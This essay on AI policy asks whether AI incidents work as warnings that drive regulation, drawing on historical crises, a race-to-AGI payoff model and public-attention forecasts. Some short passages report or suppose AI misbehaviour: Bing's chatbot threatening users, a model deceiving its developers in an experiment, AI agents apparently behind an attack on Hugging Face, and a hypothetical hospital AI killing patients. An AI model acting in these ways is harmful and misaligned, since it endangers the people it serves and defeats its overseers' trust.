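Some politicians have asked for evidence of harm before they regulate. When California's governor vetoed the state's bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

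Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that holding AI regulation to too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect harm that has no precedent. Their example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Those successes were weak evidence of safety, since a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39% chance of completing nine flights safely (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39).

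Companies also control much of the evidence about their own systems. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 led to much more disclosure, including reports by outside investigators.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, arguing that nobody can put a meaningful probability on catastrophe from advanced AI, because there are no past cases to check it against, and that governments should not base policy on such guesses. A government that acted on every speculative danger would waste a lot of money. But the lack of past cases is equally a reason not to assume that the probability is low.

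Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules on how companies develop AI, such as requirements to document risks, because these produce evidence without banning anything. The law California passed in 2025 is mostly of this kind, since it requires developers to publish their safety plans.

Governments do sometimes act on AI before a disaster but, judging by the record, only when it costs industry little. The six cases of early action on other dangers fit the same pattern.

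### What reform after a crisis depends on

Chatham House studied three crises to find out when a disaster leads to lasting reform. It concluded that reform is most likely when the problem is clear, the harm falls on all major powers, the field already has respected experts, and institutions exist to coordinate a response. The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how these conditions apply to the attack on Hugging Face.

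| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry, 2017 | COVID-19 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes |
| Harm shared by major powers | Yes | Partly | Yes, but they blamed one another | No |
| Respected experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, but politicised | Yes, in computer security |
| Institutions ready to respond | Yes | In Britain, but not internationally | Yes, but weak | A few national ones |
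| Result | New international banking rules | Reforms in Britain, little elsewhere | No strong international system | A voluntary accord and talks between the United States and China |

WannaCry is the closest of the three to the Hugging Face attack. The malicious program locked computers and demanded payment, infecting more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day. By the evening, a researcher had stopped it by buying an internet address. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then reorganised how it handles such attacks, but no international body had the authority to do the same.

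The AI incidents of July 2026 did even less visible harm, so these conditions would suggest national measures and little binding international law. That is roughly what happened in the first few months, though the agreement with China to share incident information goes a little further than the response to WannaCry.

Chatham House chose only crises that had happened and identified the conditions after seeing the results. With three cases and four conditions, almost any result would fit. The conditions are more useful as a checklist for people preparing for a crisis than as a way to predict what governments will do.

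### Whether people would recognise a warning

An AI incident can serve as a warning only if people agree on what it means. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would bring about such agreement in time. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.)

Yudkowsky's main evidence is an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room while students filled in a questionnaire. Students reported the smoke 75% of the time when they were alone, but only 10% of the time when they were sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks the students with the actors held back because they were afraid of looking foolish, not because they doubted there was smoke.

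A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it too. Philosophers call this common knowledge. Yudkowsky expects nothing to play this role for AGI, so people can either act without agreement or wait. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute he co-founded, quoted his view that those who wait will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

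Events since 2017 count against the strongest version of this claim. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023, and governments have since held summits and passed laws. Politicians can now raise the subject without much risk of embarrassment. But Yudkowsky was writing mainly about agreement that AGI is close, and experts still disagree widely about that.

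Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think disasters persuade only people who are already prepared to interpret them. Suppose an AI system that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive care patients because it concludes that their deaths would reduce suffering and costs. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

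On this view, an incident works as a warning if people already knew that such an event would be a bad sign, can recognise it quickly, and know what to do next. Even specialists have failed to agree on which AI incidents would qualify. Before ChatGPT, many of them expected general alarm if a model was caught deceiving its developers. When researchers at Anthropic reported something close to that in an experiment, specialists argued about whether it counted.

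The campaigners' account fits Hurricane Helene, which did not change people's views on climate change. It fits the disclosures of July 2026 less well. Attention didn't rise much, even though OpenAI confirmed within days that its own agents were probably responsible and about six in ten Americans already thought that AI could threaten humanity. Perhaps an incident also needs victims to draw attention, or perhaps agreeing with a pollster's statement is not enough preparation.

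### The comparison with nuclear weapons

More recently, some people who think governments could take AI risks seriously without a disaster have argued that oil spills and terrorist attacks are the wrong comparison. They argue that politicians could wait for those disasters because their own lives were not obviously at stake, whereas a single AI failure could kill everyone, including politicians. In their view, politicians should therefore treat AI as seriously as a possible war once they understand the danger. They point out that governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament.

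Governments recognised the danger of nuclear weapons early. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that a new kind of bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee within months. But American leaders responded by building the bomb, because they feared Germany would build one first.

The United States proposed international control of atomic energy only in 1946, after two bombs had killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations that June, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority that could inspect any country. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States would have given up its own bombs once the system was working.

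The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and refused to give up its veto. Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. By the mid-1980s, the two countries together had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

The United States and the Soviet Union made more progress on reducing nuclear risk after the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when they came close to nuclear war. In 1963 they set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and agreed with Britain to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. A treaty to limit the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. This progress looks more like a response to a frightening near miss than action on foresight alone.

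The nuclear example therefore supports only part of the argument. Leaders take a weapon seriously when it could kill them, but they may respond by trying to get more of these weapons than their rivals have.

Earlier disasters also seem to have threatened politicians. The fourth aircraft hijacked on 11 September 2001 was probably heading for the Capitol or the White House. In April 2020, Britain's prime minister spent three nights in intensive care with COVID-19. Politicians could have known beforehand that terrorists and pandemics might kill them, but they still gave more attention to other problems. The argument assumes that leaders will come to understand the danger from AI, but leaders failed to understand the danger in these earlier cases.

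The comparison is still somewhat convincing, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But that restraint may depend on a feature of nuclear weapons that AI lacks.

### How a warning could speed up a race

A government that decides not to start a nuclear war can expect to survive if its rival does the same. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to build AGI is different, because a country that holds back would still suffer if its rival's system caused a catastrophe. In his mathematical model, two players compete to deploy an AGI worth *V*. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. The system is safe with probability π, in which case the loser gets a share *S* of the value. If it isn't safe, both players suffer damage *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

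first to deploy: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

other player: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever *V* is above:

*V\** = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

For example, let *I* be 10, π be 0.8 and *S* be zero. The threshold is 12.5, whether *D* is 100 or a million. If *D* is 100, a player with no rival would wait until *V* reached 37.5, when the expected gain would first cover the expected damage. When *V* is between 12.5 and 37.5, players in a race deploy a system that they expect to leave them worse off. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

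In this model, a small disaster that made both sides fear a larger one would raise *D* and change nothing. It could even speed up the race if each side believed its own system was safer than the other's. When *S* is zero, the threshold then becomes:

*V\** = (*I* − *D*(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If each side thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance, the threshold is 6.25 when *D*, the damage they fear, is 100, and zero when *D* is 200. A warning that raised *D* from 100 to 200 would therefore give both sides a reason to deploy immediately.

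This result depends on what companies learn from the warning. Tan considers a warning that increases *D*, but the disclosures of July 2026 gave companies more reason to doubt that they could control their systems, which would lower π. If π fell from 0.8 to 0.4 for both sides in the first example, the threshold would double from 12.5 to 25. A warning of this kind could therefore slow the race even in Tan's model.

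The model also assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. Lisa Abraham and her colleagues at the research organisation RAND modelled an earlier stage, when each side is still deciding whether to race. They found that both sides can have good reason to hold back if an AI catastrophe would harm them more than winning would benefit them. A warning that led them to expect greater harm would then help persuade them to hold back.

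The response to the incidents of 2026 had elements of both models. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China, as a player in Tan's race would. But company executives called for restraint, and the United States and China agreed to talk.

Tan accepts that a severe enough warning could work if it led governments to change the payoffs. Governments could make companies pay a large deposit, to be forfeited if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate, or make the winner share its gains. If the two sides shared the gains equally, neither would have a reason to go first.

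### The bias in studying disasters

People on every side of this debate argue mostly from disasters that happened, which can make governments look worse at prevention than they are. Suppose there are 100 serious dangers and governments act early on 50 of them, cutting the chance of a disaster in each case from 20% to 4%.

| | Governments acted early | Governments did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dangers | 50 | 50 |
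| Expected disasters | 2 | 10 |

Governments acted on half of all the dangers, but they neglected ten of the twelve (83%) that led to disasters. A historian who studied only the disasters would therefore overestimate how often governments fail to act. The more effective early action is, the larger this error becomes, because fewer of the dangers that governments act on lead to disasters.

Researchers can also overestimate how much governments learn from disasters. They tend to study famous cases, and some disasters, such as Chernobyl, are famous partly because of the reforms that followed. Together, the two biases make disasters seem more necessary for reform, and more likely to lead to it, than they are.

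As with the cases of early action, a fairer sample would start from a list of dangers that someone compiled in advance, such as Britain's national risk register. It would also include:

- minor incidents and near misses as well as disasters, whether or not journalists covered them;
- measures of public, media and official attention at regular intervals, from before anyone knew how each danger would turn out;
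- a definition of government action that researchers fixed before they looked at the results.

For AI, the sample would include the Bing chatbot's threats and the attack on Hugging Face. But any list of dangers that officials compile will omit those they didn't imagine.

Even a fair sample could not settle the question for the worst risks, because nobody would be left to record how governments had behaved before a disaster that killed everyone. Researchers can study attention to smaller disasters and assume that the same patterns hold, but leaders might behave differently if they believed that everyone's survival was at stake.

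### What forecasters expected

Recorded forecasts are a fairer test of how well people understand public attention, because forecasters can't change them after seeing the polls. The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) reports that the share was less than 0.5% when the survey opened and that the median forecast was 2%.

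The result was about 0.625%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, so the median forecast was about three times too high. Even 0.625% may be an overestimate, because the organisers averaged four monthly Gallup polls and seem to have counted each asterisk, which can mean anything up to 0.5%, as exactly 0.5%. Three asterisks and one reading of 1% would then average 0.625%.

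The 421 respondents were unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They were good at predicting the technology. For example, they expected a top score of 40% on a test of very difficult mathematics problems, and the actual score was 40.7%. But they underestimated the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, expecting $16 billion when the true figure was $30.4 billion.

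The forecasters therefore didn't exaggerate everything about AI. Some who gave the highest forecasts for public attention expected job losses and safety fears to make it rise suddenly. People who think about AI every day may find it hard to imagine how seldom others do, which would be an example of the availability heuristic.

But a person can expect very fast progress in AI without expecting the public to notice. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that members of the AI Futures Project's staff, who are known for expecting very fast progress, did better than most respondents on the question about public attention.

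People who bet on the same question did no better. In December 2024, bettors on Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* gave an 18% chance to the range that proved correct, 0.51–1%, and a 51% chance to anything above 1%.

Forecasters on another site, Metaculus, expect much greater public attention by January 2028. *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025) showed an estimate of 19.3% for that month in both August and October 2025. By early July 2026, about two weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the estimate was 11.7%. The number of forecasters listed also fell, from 136 to 96, so the two estimates may not represent the same people. One reason users gave for a low estimate was that technology had stayed below 0.5% through three years of news about AI.

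Even reaching 11.7% would require the share of Americans naming AI to double about every four and a half months, starting from 1% in September 2026. More Americans would then name AI than named immigration (10%) or the war in the Middle East (7%) in that month's Gallup poll.

### A forecast with and without a shock

A deadly AI incident could produce such a rise, but its effect would probably fade. One way to estimate the share in January 2028 is to combine a level without any incident, *s₀*, with the remainder of a peak, *P*, that came *a* months earlier and has a half-life of *h* months:

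share = *s₀* + (*P* − *s₀*) × 2^(−*a*/*h*)

All the inputs here are illustrative. The example assumes that 2% of Americans would name AI in January 2028 without a deadly incident, and that any incident happens eight months before then. After the smaller incident, mentions of AI follow the pattern set by the 2015 attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, when mentions of terrorism reached 16% and fell by half in about 1.7 months. After the larger one, they follow the pattern of the shocks of 2001 and 2020, with a peak of 45% and a half-life of nine months.

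| | Assumed chance | Share naming AI in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| No deadly incident | 85% | 2% |
| Incident that kills dozens of people | 12% | 2.5% |
| Incident that kills thousands or disrupts daily life nationwide | 3% | 25% |
| Weighted average | | 2.8% |

Eight months after the smaller incident, the rise would have almost disappeared. The larger incident would still have a big effect, but it is too unlikely to raise the average much. Tripling its chance to 9% would raise the average only to about 4%.

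The level of attention without an incident matters much more. If it were 10% instead of 2%, the average would be nearly 11%, close to the Metaculus estimate. Metaculus normally reports the median of its users' forecasts, and a 3% chance of a large shock hardly affects a median. So unless most of these forecasters think a disaster is more likely than not, they must expect attention to grow without one.

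Job losses seem the most likely cause of such growth. But people who lost jobs to AI might answer "unemployment", which would keep AI's share in Gallup's table low.

The date of the poll could matter as much as the number of deaths. If the smaller incident happened one month before the poll instead of eight, the share would be about 11%. Someone who saw only that result could easily mistake a brief reaction for a lasting change in what Americans worry about.
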